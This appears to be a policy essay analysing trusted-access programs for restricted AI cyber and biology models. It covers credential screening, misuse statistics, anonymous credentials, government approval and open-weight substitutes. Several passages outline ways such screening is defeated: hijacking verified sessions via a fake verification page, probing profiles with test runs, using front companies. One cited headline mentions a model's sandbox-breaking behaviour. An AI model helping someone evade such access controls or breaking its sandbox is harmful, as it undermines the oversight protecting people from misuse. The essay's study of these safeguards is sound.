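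There is some evidence that users put the models to good use once they have access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that Poland's national cyber-response team used its models to help find six flaws in software for network routers, which the manufacturer then fixed. In a European review of 27 software projects, maintainers assessed 88 potential flaws that researchers had found with several AI models and confirmed 95% of them. These are actual outcomes, which refusal tests don't measure. But the 95% reflects the accuracy of the findings rather than users' behavior, and the examples come from government agencies that were unlikely to misuse the models.

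A count of refusals would be hard to interpret even if the companies released one. Anthropic may turn down an organization because its main business isn't defensive, because Anthropic can't confirm its identity, or because of the laws where it operates. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. In an earlier version of its guide, it warned that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake. The refused applicants therefore probably include many honest firms and an unknown number of criminals.

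### Why a clean record could mislead

Misuse is rare, so a program can have a perfect record by luck. If none of a program's n members has misused the model, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. For a program with 5,000 members, that is 0.06%, or three times the 0.02% threshold in the earlier example. To be confident that the rate was below the threshold, the provider would need about 15,000 members with no misuse, and it would have to be sure of noticing every case.

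In practice it notices only some of them, and it may watch approved users more closely than others, or less closely if they have zero data retention. Either difference can reverse or invent a result, as in these made-up figures:

| Situation | Group | Actual misusers per 10,000 | Share detected | Recorded misusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The credential works, and the provider watches approved users closely | Approved | 10 | 80% | 8 |
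| | Unverified | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| The credential has no effect, and approved users have zero data retention | Approved | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| | Unverified | 100 | 50% | 50 |

In the first situation, approved users misuse the model a tenth as often as other users but appear to misuse it more often. In the second, a credential that doesn't predict misuse appears to reduce it by 90%.

The safeguards also change what the provider records. A classifier may block an unverified user's request for an exploit and log a violation, but if an approved user makes the same request, the model answers it and the log shows permitted work. A comparison of blocked requests would therefore make the approved user look less risky, even if both users planned the same attack.

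Thieves will commit some of the misuse on approved accounts. Anthropic describes a criminal group that sent victims to a fake copy of a company's identity-verification page. The page passed everything to the real one, so the victims completed a genuine check and the criminals took over the verified session. If criminals took over a Daybreak account this way, the credential would still have described an honest person. Stricter vetting wouldn't prevent another such theft, but better account security might, so the provider needs to count thefts separately from misuse by the approved person.

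The missing information about refused applicants is harder to recover. Lenders have the same problem, because they never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid. Suppose a provider approves 9,000 of 10,000 applicants, and nine of those approved misuse the model, a rate of 0.1%. The provider can't tell from its records how many of the 1,000 refused applicants would have misused it. If one would have, the rate among them is also 0.1%, and the check did no better than refusing applicants at random. If 100 would have, the check stopped 100 of 109 potential misusers.

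Tracking what refused applicants do next only partly shows whether credentials predict behavior. These applicants go back to a model with standard safeguards, or to another company's model, so they never have the access that approved users could misuse. Approved users may also behave well because they know the provider is monitoring them. In that case, misuse might rise if the provider kept the credential check but stopped monitoring.

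### Laboratories and insiders

Older screening systems have longer track records. The one most like a trusted-access program for biology is the Federal Select Agent Program's risk assessment, in which the FBI checks each person who seeks access against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. The law bars fugitives, unlawful drug users and people convicted of serious crimes, among others. An approval lasts at most three years.

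Congress required these assessments in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators in the fall of 2001. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) set out the FBI's conclusion that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army biodefense laboratory, had sent the letters alone. Ivins died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A National Research Council review in 2011 found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from.

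If the FBI was right, the attacker had nearly every credential a biology program could require, including a known identity, a respected employer, rare expertise and authority to handle the material. He also kept his laboratory access for several years after the new assessments began, which implies that he passed one.

One attack can't show that the assessments are useless. They may have excluded other dangerous people or discouraged them from applying, and nobody can count any attacks this prevented. Restricted access also helped investigators, because only a limited number of people could have taken bacteria from the flask that the FBI identified as the source. Even so, Ivins wasn't publicly named until almost seven years after the letters were sent.

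An AI provider that keeps its logs could identify a suspect account much faster. But investigators could compare the anthrax spores' genetic features with laboratory samples, and a model's advice leaves no such mark on what someone makes with it, so they would first need a reason to look at the provider's logs.

An honest insider can also contribute to a harmful project without knowing it. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Nearly all of them would have passed a background check, because the harmful intent belonged to the people running the institution.

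Anthropic's own biology cases raise the same difficulty. They involve working scientists who reached Claude from unsupported countries, sometimes through resellers that hid the scientists' locations. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. One grant application involved risky work on a virus at a military research institute. Verifying the scientists' employer would have helped there, since the military connection was part of what worried Anthropic, but it wouldn't have shown what they planned to do.

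Anthropic concludes from these cases that trusted-user programs are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. The cases support part of that argument, because Anthropic's classifiers couldn't tell beneficial toxin research from harmful research, but the classifiers' failure isn't evidence that trusted-user programs would succeed. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so institutional affiliation alone would have been a crude guide to which ones deserved concern.

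### Banks, airports and explosives

Banks have checked customers' identities and reported suspicious transactions for decades. In fiscal year 2023, banks and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports, according to FinCEN, the US Treasury agency that collects them. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze perhaps 0.2% of the criminal money moving through the financial system. This shows that a great deal of crime can go undetected even with a very large reporting system. The estimate is weak evidence about deterrence, however, because it leaves out criminals who never tried to use a bank.

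For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman used invented identities to email more than 3,700 firms around the world that set up companies for clients, and asked to form a company confidentially. In 48% of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% it didn't ask for any. International rules called for identity checks, but a criminal who wanted a front company could keep asking firms until one skipped them. An AI provider that accepts company registration as evidence depends partly on how well firms like these check their clients' identities.

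Feldman and colleagues model their biology proposal on banking, where they argue that identity checks and monitoring help authorities trace and disrupt illicit money. That benefit may carry over to AI if providers keep records, but screening carries over less well because providers have fewer confirmed cases of misuse to learn from.

Airports are a better guide to what happens when attackers test a screening system. In 2001, US airlines used a computer program that selected passengers for extra screening based on details of their travel. The 9/11 Commission found that the program or airline staff had selected ten of the 19 hijackers. This had almost no effect, because the extra screening covered only their checked bags. If the program selected few ordinary passengers, its selections were informative but led to the wrong kind of screening.

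Chakrabarti and Strauss argued in *Carnival Booth* (2002) that attackers could defeat this kind of selection by probing it. Members of a group take harmless flights and note who gets extra checks. The profile depends on stable facts about each person, so someone who passes several times will probably pass again. The group then sends that person on the real attack.

Suppose an airport can search 10% of its passengers and chooses them with a profile that flags 60% of attackers and always treats the same person the same way. If attackers don't test the profile, they are six times as likely to be searched as they would be under random selection. But in a group of five attackers, there is a 92% chance that the profile misses at least one. The group can use test flights to find someone the profile misses, then send that person to carry out the attack. This reduces the chance that the airport searches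 the person who carries out the attack to about 8%, slightly below the 10% chance under random selection.

Trusted-traveler programs share this weakness because applicants learn whether they have passed. Members of TSA PreCheck get lighter screening at US airports for five years after a background check. The Transportation Security Administration still screens every member and selects some at random for more thorough checks. An AI provider can also audit approved accounts at random, in addition to following up on alerts. The comparison is imperfect because a machine can find a weapon in a bag, but an auditor reading a request for an exploit can't see whether the user has permission to use it.

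Licensing of explosives precursors, ordinary chemicals that people can make into bombs, is the closest parallel to a dual-use request. European Union rules that took effect in 2021 bar members of the public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations unless their country offers a license and they qualify for one. Businesses don't need a license, but they must show the seller what business they are in. Sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

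The business route is difficult to secure, as an attack that predates these rules shows. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, had registered a farming business, which worked as a false credential by giving him an ordinary reason to buy the fertilizer he used in a bomb. Norway's official inquiry, the 22 July Commission, reported in 2012 that customs officers had sent his name to the security service months before the attack because of a small purchase from a chemical supplier abroad. The service didn't follow it up in time, so the record was useful mainly after the attack.

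A precursor license can still make an attack harder. Someone who needs a large amount has to buy it, store it and explain why they need it, and a seller can compare the order with the size of the buyer's farm. A model's answer needs no physical storage, and the user can copy it without limit. The license also limits each purchase, while most AI approvals let an account make many different requests.

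### How to measure what a credential predicts

Researchers can measure how well a credential predicts later results if they can see those results for people with and without it. *Stranded Credentials* (Yao, 2026) does this for Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the best predictions. Successful entrants earn medals, which they display as evidence of skill. Kaggle scores each entry against answers that entrants can't see, so Yao could compare earlier medals with later performance.

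The study covers 444,698 entries by 197,561 people in 214 competitions. Yao compared people only with others in the same competition, which keeps hard competitions from making their entrants look weak. An AI provider should similarly compare users who make the same kind of request. Yao recorded several predictions before running the analysis and rejected some of them because they did not match the results.

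In results from before ChatGPT, a Kaggle medal less than a year old predicted a competition finish 10 to 12 percentile points higher. Older medals predicted very little. Recent medals kept most of their predictive value after AI tools spread, probably in part because Kaggle had checked the performance behind them. About half of the decline in one type of medal's predictive value came from age alone, because Kaggle had largely stopped awarding it while people continued to display their old ones.

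Intentions may not fade at the same rate as skills, but a provider could run the same test by grouping approved firms by the age of their evidence. If firms with a four-year-old accreditation later broke the rules more often than firms with a new one, the provider would have a reason to require renewal. It could also compare kinds of evidence, such as a CVE credit, a testing accreditation and a company registration.

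Kaggle's official tiers, which count a person's medals over a lifetime, explained less than 5% of the differences in performance within a competition after AI tools arrived. They were still useful for selection. Among the top 10% of entrants by tier, 31.8% finished in the top tenth of their competition, compared with 13.9% of all entrants. (The second figure is above 10% because Yao credits every member of a team with its result.)

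The share of differences explained would be even more misleading for something as rare as misuse. In the earlier invented example, the credential had a likelihood ratio of 100, but it would explain only about 0.15% of the variation in who is malicious, because almost nobody is malicious, whether or not they hold the credential. A provider should therefore report misuse rates for each group instead of a single score for how well the credential predicts misuse.

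The Kaggle method doesn't transfer directly to trusted-access programs. Yao could see results for everyone who competed, because people without medals can still enter a competition and get a score. An AI provider can't see how the applicants it refuses would have used their access. Providers also have to detect misuse that people try to hide, whereas Kaggle measures skill that entrants want to show.

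### A study that providers could run

A provider could fill many of these gaps without giving suspected criminals access to dangerous capabilities. An outside research group should run the study and publish its plan in advance, so that the provider can't drop an embarrassing result.

The first part would test how well the provider screens applicants. Auditors would submit 200 false applications. The provider's senior management would approve the test, but the reviewers wouldn't know about it. Some applications would use a company registered the month before, and others a year-old company with a polished website and invented client work. The auditors would vary how much they spent on each application, because a check that stops a $500 attempt may not stop a $20,000 one. As soon as the provider approved an application, the auditors would close the account without using the model.

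If ten of the 200 passed, the estimated pass rate would be 5%, and the true rate for applications of that kind would probably be between about 2% and 9%. Combined with the pass rate for honest applicants, this rate gives the likelihood ratio for the kinds of fraud the auditors tried. The audit wouldn't measure how often real criminals try them, and it wouldn't catch someone like Ivins, whose credentials were genuine.

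The second part would randomize the order in which people get access. Reviews already take days or weeks, so a provider could approve 2,000 qualified applicants and randomly choose half to start now and half to start three months later. Anyone responding to an active attack should be exempt from the delay. During those three months, researchers could compare how many flaws each half reported and fixed, how many complaints it received from system owners, and how often it turned to other models. Random selection makes the halves similar, so a clear difference would come from the access.

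Everyone in this comparison has the credential, so it shows what access changes but not whether the credential matters. To learn that, the provider would have to admit some people without the credential. It could do this safely for low-risk work, such as analyzing malware in a sandbox. It could admit a random few of the applicants it would refuse only for insufficient paperwork, and monitor them in the same way as approved users. If the two groups behaved alike, the paperwork requirement would be excluding people without reducing misuse. Nobody should try this with exploit development or dangerous biology, where the harm from a single mistake could far outweigh the value of the information.

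OpenAI may already have data of this kind. If the verification fault in Daybreak Blue let people in without a valid check, OpenAI could compare their use of the model with that of properly verified users over the same weeks.

In the third part, reviewers would read a random sample of sessions from approved, refused and unverified users who made similar requests. The sample would include sessions that no automated system had flagged, which is the only way to estimate how much the monitoring misses. Software would remove names and account details, and reviewers would see the requests but not the answers, because a full answer would reveal that the user had special access. Two people would score each session separately. Customers with zero data retention would have to opt in, and the results might not apply to those who declined.

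The researchers would also have to look outside the conversation to learn whether penetration testers had permission. For 300 sampled tests, they could ask the approved firm for the signed authorization and then confirm it with the system's owner. If firms couldn't produce a valid authorization for six of the 300 tests, the failure rate would be 2%, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 4%.

Some firms keep poor records, so a missing authorization doesn't prove an attack. But missing authorizations are probably much more common than confirmed attacks, so a study of a few hundred firms could detect differences that a count of attacks would miss. The provider could then check whether firms with an accreditation, a CVE credit or only a year-old registration lack authorizations more often, and stop relying on evidence that makes no difference to that rate.

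## Who is left out, who decides, and what the restriction buys

A program that relies on documents turns away some honest people who don't have them. A freelance researcher may have spent ten years reporting serious flaws without an employer or an accreditation. Anthropic accepts individuals only for Defense Access, and only on a paid plan. Help Net Security reports that independent researchers may qualify if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI takes individual applications only for Daybreak Blue. A few individuals have Red access as an exception, but nobody can apply for an exception.

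A freelancer can therefore get help confirming a flaw but not developing a full exploit. Starting a company wouldn't solve this quickly, because Anthropic's route for small testing firms requires them to have been registered for at least a year and to have two certified testers.

Location can rule out an applicant regardless of their record. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and can't approve accounts where it is unavailable. Anthropic considers the laws where an organization operates, including the risk that somebody could force the organization to hand over its access. An honest firm can't remove that risk by sending more evidence about itself.

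Anthropic's Project Glasswing had no Indian members at first. According to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026), the Indian industry association Nasscom reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used around the world. Anthropic expanded the program in June, and IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 countries, including India. The other 13 are all wealthy, and none is in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic hasn't confirmed the list, which is incomplete, since the company spoke of more than 15 countries. CX Today reports that even in Britain, a wealthy country, some financial institutions were frustrated that they lacked access.

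Cost is the easiest barrier to remove. OpenAI takes applications for subsidized Daybreak access from nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. According to S&P Global, a US executive order of June 2 called on federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. These measures don't help people who can afford the model but lack the credentials to get access.

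Manual review could admit some of those people. In the earlier invented example, 39,960 legitimate users and about 99 malicious ones lacked the credential. Suppose they all apply, and reviewers read each applicant's published work, call a reference, and approve 75% of the legitimate applicants and 5% of the malicious ones. That would admit 29,970 more legitimate users and about five more malicious ones. The malicious share of this group would be about 0.017%, just under the 0.02% threshold. At half an hour each, the reviews would keep about ten people busy for a year. A large AI company could afford that, but if the reviewers approved more than about 6% of the malicious applicants, instead of 5%, the harm would exceed the benefit.

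Regional certifiers could share the work. A national incident-response team or a university can read local company registers and speak the applicant's language, and may already know the applicant. In its framework for biology tools, NTI asks for similar flexibility toward scientists at less familiar institutions. But a certifier that took bribes or followed an intelligence agency's orders could approve many malicious users at once, so the provider would have to vet the certifiers. A researcher who studies her own government's spyware may also be afraid to ask a state body for a certificate. Neither company's published rules provide for regional certifiers.

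Providers can also reduce what people lose by lacking a credential. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the broadly available Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests in early testing than its predecessor. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Companies with a Claude Enterprise plan can also run the restricted Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a code-scanning product, without joining the verification program. The freelancer benefits from the reduced blocking but probably not from the Enterprise option, and Fable still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation.

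### Proving a qualification without giving a name

Some people have the right documents but don't want to show them. Verification links their legal name, through their account, to questions about breaking into a router or helping a virus evade immunity. These questions can look incriminating out of context, and a data breach or court order could expose them years later.

Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on anonymous credentials, which let people prove one fact about themselves and nothing else. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, applied the idea to AI. They were worried about AI systems that pose as people online, and about websites responding by demanding everyone's legal identity. A personhood credential would let a user prove that they are a human being without revealing which one. The paper isn't about access to dangerous capabilities, but the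 same technique could let a penetration tester prove that she is certified. It would work roughly like this:

1. A trusted issuer, such as a professional body, checks the tester's documents and puts a digitally signed credential on her phone.
2. When she applies to an AI provider, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the provider she holds a valid credential of that kind, without showing the credential or her name.
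3. The phone also combines a secret in the credential with the provider's name to produce a pseudonym. She always has the same pseudonym with that provider and a different one with every other.
4. If the provider bans her, it blocks the pseudonym. She can't sign up again with the same credential because it would produce the same pseudonym.

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for such a system. An issuer may give each person only one credential, since otherwise a banned user could use another. It must also be impossible to link a person's pseudonyms to each other or trace them to her, even if the issuer and all the providers pool their records.

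Proof of personhood alone wouldn't help a provider screen for malice, because malicious users are about as likely as legitimate ones to have it (a likelihood ratio of about 1). It would make bans more effective, however, since an operator who now opens hundreds of accounts would need hundreds of people's credentials. An anonymous professional certificate would help with screening too. If legitimate users are 100 times as likely as malicious ones to hold it, that remains true when the provider doesn't learn the holder's name.

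The provider loses deterrence. In the earlier example of a criminal who sets up a fake security company, only the expected penalty kept the attempt from being worthwhile. If nobody can trace the user, that penalty disappears. After an attack, the provider could give the police a pseudonym and a set of conversations, but neither it nor the issuer could supply a name.

One compromise is identity escrow, in which a third party holds a key that reveals the name behind a pseudonym and may use it only under a court order. This restores much of the deterrence, but users lose the guarantee that nobody can trace them, and the keyholder becomes a target for hackers and governments.

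Anonymous credentials may protect identity less well in practice than in theory. If a country has four certified experts on a pathogen, proof of that certificate narrows the user down to four people, and a payment card or a remark in the chat may reveal which one. Anonymous credentials are therefore probably best suited to large professions and moderately risky work. A lab seeking help with dangerous pathogens has to identify itself anyway, because so much of the evidence for trusting it is about the institution.

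Parts of the technology are in use. Adler and colleagues point to a Person Credential in British Columbia and to the European Union's plans for privacy-preserving digital wallets. In 2025, Google added zero-knowledge proofs of age to its Wallet app, which let users prove they are old enough for a service without giving a date of birth. EU law gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer citizens a digital identity wallet. These systems mostly cover age and civil identity, but a trusted-access program would need issuers for professional facts. OpenAI and Anthropic still ask individuals to verify their identity. Adler and colleagues suggest building personhood credentials on top of digital driver's licenses, which Anthropic's identity check doesn't accept.

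### How many defenders should have access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners in April, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organizations. In June Anthropic added about 150, for a total of about 200. It chose organizations whose code many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

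The case for starting with a few well-chosen users is that they can protect a very large number of people, because so many people use the same software. Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video tool built into many other programs, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Once the maintainers fixed the flaw, everyone who installed the update was safer, including people who will never have access to the model.

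This rule selects mostly for importance. A power company is a good candidate because helping it does enough good to justify a little more risk, but its importance doesn't make its employees less likely to misuse the model. The rule also leaves out software that only one hospital uses, which no outside maintainer will fix. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, and if the number is 200,000, Glasswing had reached one in a thousand.

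OpenAI argued for wider access from the start. In *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, Gold reported for CNN that the company had decided to open Trusted Access for Cyber to vetted federal, state and local government offices. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the company shouldn't reserve these tools for the "Fortune 50" or be among the "sole determinants of who gets access to our tools". But OpenAI still approves or rejects each application, and it warns that even a signed contract doesn't guarantee access.

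Whoever makes these decisions also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. Glasswing's first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. A small rival could lose customers to them because it lacks the model, even if its engineers are just as good.

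The two companies' positions have since moved closer together, and on access for individuals they have partly reversed. Individuals can now get the newest Anthropic models with relaxed safeguards, but not the newest OpenAI models. Since October, individuals with Defense Access have been able to use Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to the model that only about 50 organizations had in April, although they face more safeguards than users in the higher tiers. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT‑6 Sol and several older models, but its users get the standard safeguards on the newer GPT‑6.1 Sol, GPT‑6.2 Sol and GPT‑6.2 Astra.

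### What Glasswing's partners found

Anthropic reports that partners using Mythos models found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Its own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. According to CNA, more than 33,000 of these, about a quarter, have so far been rated critical or high severity.

The partners' figure comes from 33 reports, which average about 3,900 vulnerabilities each. ETV Bharat notes that organizations classified their findings differently and that fewer than half said how many flaws they had fixed. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times greater because most partners aren't in the data. That would follow if the missing partners did about as well as those that reported, but organizations with impressive results may have been more willing to report them.

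The savings in labor may be large. Booz Allen, a US government contractor, said one analyst reviewed eight live systems containing 138 code repositories in 12 days, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The firm said a review of that size used to take a larger team several months.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. In June, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 1,596 vulnerabilities reported to open-source maintainers and 97 fixed. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings from its own work, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger. Maintainers had fixed 202 of those, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Among the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude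 rated 91.5% critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3%.

Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. The ledger may be out of date, since Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 fixes. It also covers different flaws from the partners' 129,000. A bank that finds a flaw in its own software can assign an engineer to it the same day, but Anthropic has to check each open-source finding and then wait for a volunteer. The ledger is therefore a poor guide to how many of the 129,000 remain open. It does suggest that helping more people find flaws in open-source code would achieve little without more people to fix them. Wider access would help more with private code, where whoever finds the flaw can also repair it.

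Some of the benefit these figures measure didn't depend on restricted models. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%, a difference of about 150 flaws. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found were missed by every other frontier model it tried, which means at least one other model found each of the rest. Both results come through Anthropic, and neither measures attacks. They suggest that the strongest model adds a valuable minority of the findings, and that defenders without it can still find most of the same flaws if they have a good model that doesn't refuse the task.

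### The government's part in choosing users

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asked AI developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to their most advanced models. IDM reports that compliance was voluntary and that the order explicitly created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the government issued the export control directive that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

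The government partly reversed the directive two weeks later. The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) describes the approved group as "trusted" American organizations. *Trump Admin Clears Anthropic's Mythos AI for 100+ US Orgs* (Park, 2026) reports that the approval also covered their foreign employees. If so, the government had switched from checking a person's nationality to checking their employer.

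OpenAI's next release went through a similar process. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol went first to about 20 customers approved by the administration. OpenAI didn't name them. It complied with the request but objected to this kind of government process becoming "the long-term default". It expected to release the model more broadly within weeks.

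The criteria for approval aren't public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* calls membership in the government's "trusted partner" program one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America and reports that people outside the administration are confused about the program. A company that doesn't know the criteria can't prepare a good application or show that officials misapplied them.

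The US government still helps choose who gets Specialized Access, the top tier of Anthropic's program. It reviews every new applicant together with Anthropic, which says it hopes to open the tier to more organizations in the US and abroad. A European electricity company that wants to test its own grid at this level therefore has to pass a review that involves American officials, even if its government has already approved the test.

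### Whether nationality or official approval predicts use

No published study appears to test whether an AI user's nationality predicts misuse. Some attackers are state-sponsored, including GTG‑1002, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state, but such groups can hide their nationality by using a stolen American account or a front company in Delaware. A nationality check also would not have flagged the main suspect in the anthrax letters, an American who worked at an Army laboratory.

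Even a fairly strong link between nationality and misuse would rarely justify a ban. Suppose half of the legitimate users in the earlier example are American, but only a quarter of the malicious ones are. Being American then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so restricting access to Americans would lower the malicious share from 0.1% to 0.05%. This is still above the 0.02% threshold, so nationality couldn't replace the credential.

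In this example, restricting access to American credential holders gives up more benefit than the harm it prevents. Suppose nationality varies in the same way among credential holders. Answering all of them produces 59,940 in benefit and 3,000 in expected harm. Answering only the Americans cuts the harm to 750 but also halves the benefit to 29,970. Excluding foreigners would be the right choice only if one malicious answer did between about 67,000 and 200,000 times as much harm as a legitimate answer does good. The provider should answer all credential holders below that range and none above it.

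Deterrence depends on whether a government can punish someone, which depends more on where that person lives and works than on their nationality. A French engineer at a hospital in Chicago is easier for American prosecutors to reach than an American living in a country that won't extradite him.

Official approval could be evidence that an organization is trustworthy. An intelligence agency may know that a respectable-looking security firm is a front, which an AI company could not learn from a registration number. But approval could also reflect lobbying or a company's relationship with the White House. The administration that approved Mythos customers had been in a lawsuit with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a national security risk after the company raised concerns about military uses of AI. If officials approve organizations for reasons unrelated to misuse, their approval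 has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it doesn't change the estimated odds of misuse.

An outside auditor could investigate which it is without seeing any secrets. The government would give the auditor a list of approved and rejected organizations, and the auditor would check whether the approved ones had better security, fewer past violations and clearer authority over the systems they test. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of government and industry members might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also set criteria for access and hear appeals, although Anthropic didn't propose that.

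### How long a restriction lasts

The restriction works only while attackers can't get a similar model elsewhere, whoever selects the users. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it without showing a credential. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put two leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability.

If that gap applied to Claude Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have followed between early August and early November 2026. In June, Anthropic forecast a later date. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. Both estimates are uncertain. The gap may be longer than average on the hardest tasks, such as building a working exploit against a well-defended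 target. It could also shrink if competitors train their models on a restricted model's answers, which is another reason for providers to verify their users.

Some critics believe the availability of substitutes had already weakened the June directive. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. He told reporters he found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to the Los Angeles Times. His argument concerns Fable, which had strong safeguards, so it applies less to Mythos.

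Substitutes such as open-weight models weaken the case for a restriction mainly if attackers adopt them faster than defenders do. If both groups could get 90% of the same help from an open-weight model, the added harm and benefit of each answer would both fall by 90%, leaving their ratio unchanged. But a bank may take months to approve an unfamiliar model that a criminal can start using immediately. Suppose the added harm of answering a malicious request falls from 5,000 to 250, while the added benefit of answering a legitimate one falls only from 1 to 0.8. Answering people without the credential would then produce about 32,000 in benefit and 25,000 in harm, so the provider should drop the credential requirement.

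A lead of a few months can still be valuable in cybersecurity if defenders use it to fix flaws. Suppose they find 100 serious flaws in the first month, and attackers get an equally good model in the seventh. If software owners have fixed 80 by then, attackers can exploit only 20. If repairs go as slowly as they did in Anthropic's open-source ledger, where about 7% of findings were fixed after five months, attackers can exploit more than 90. Spending on repairs may therefore help defenders as much as another month of restricted access.

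A provider can restrict each new model and relax the limits on older ones as substitutes catch up. OpenAI's current rules for Daybreak Blue look much like this. No model then has to stay restricted for more than a few months, but defenders outside the top tier are always working with slightly older tools.

Defenders can do less with the extra time in biology than in software. A software company can find and patch a flaw within weeks, while a new vaccine usually takes much longer. The months gained would be most useful for measures that work against many pathogens at once, such as better screening of DNA orders and earlier detection of outbreaks.
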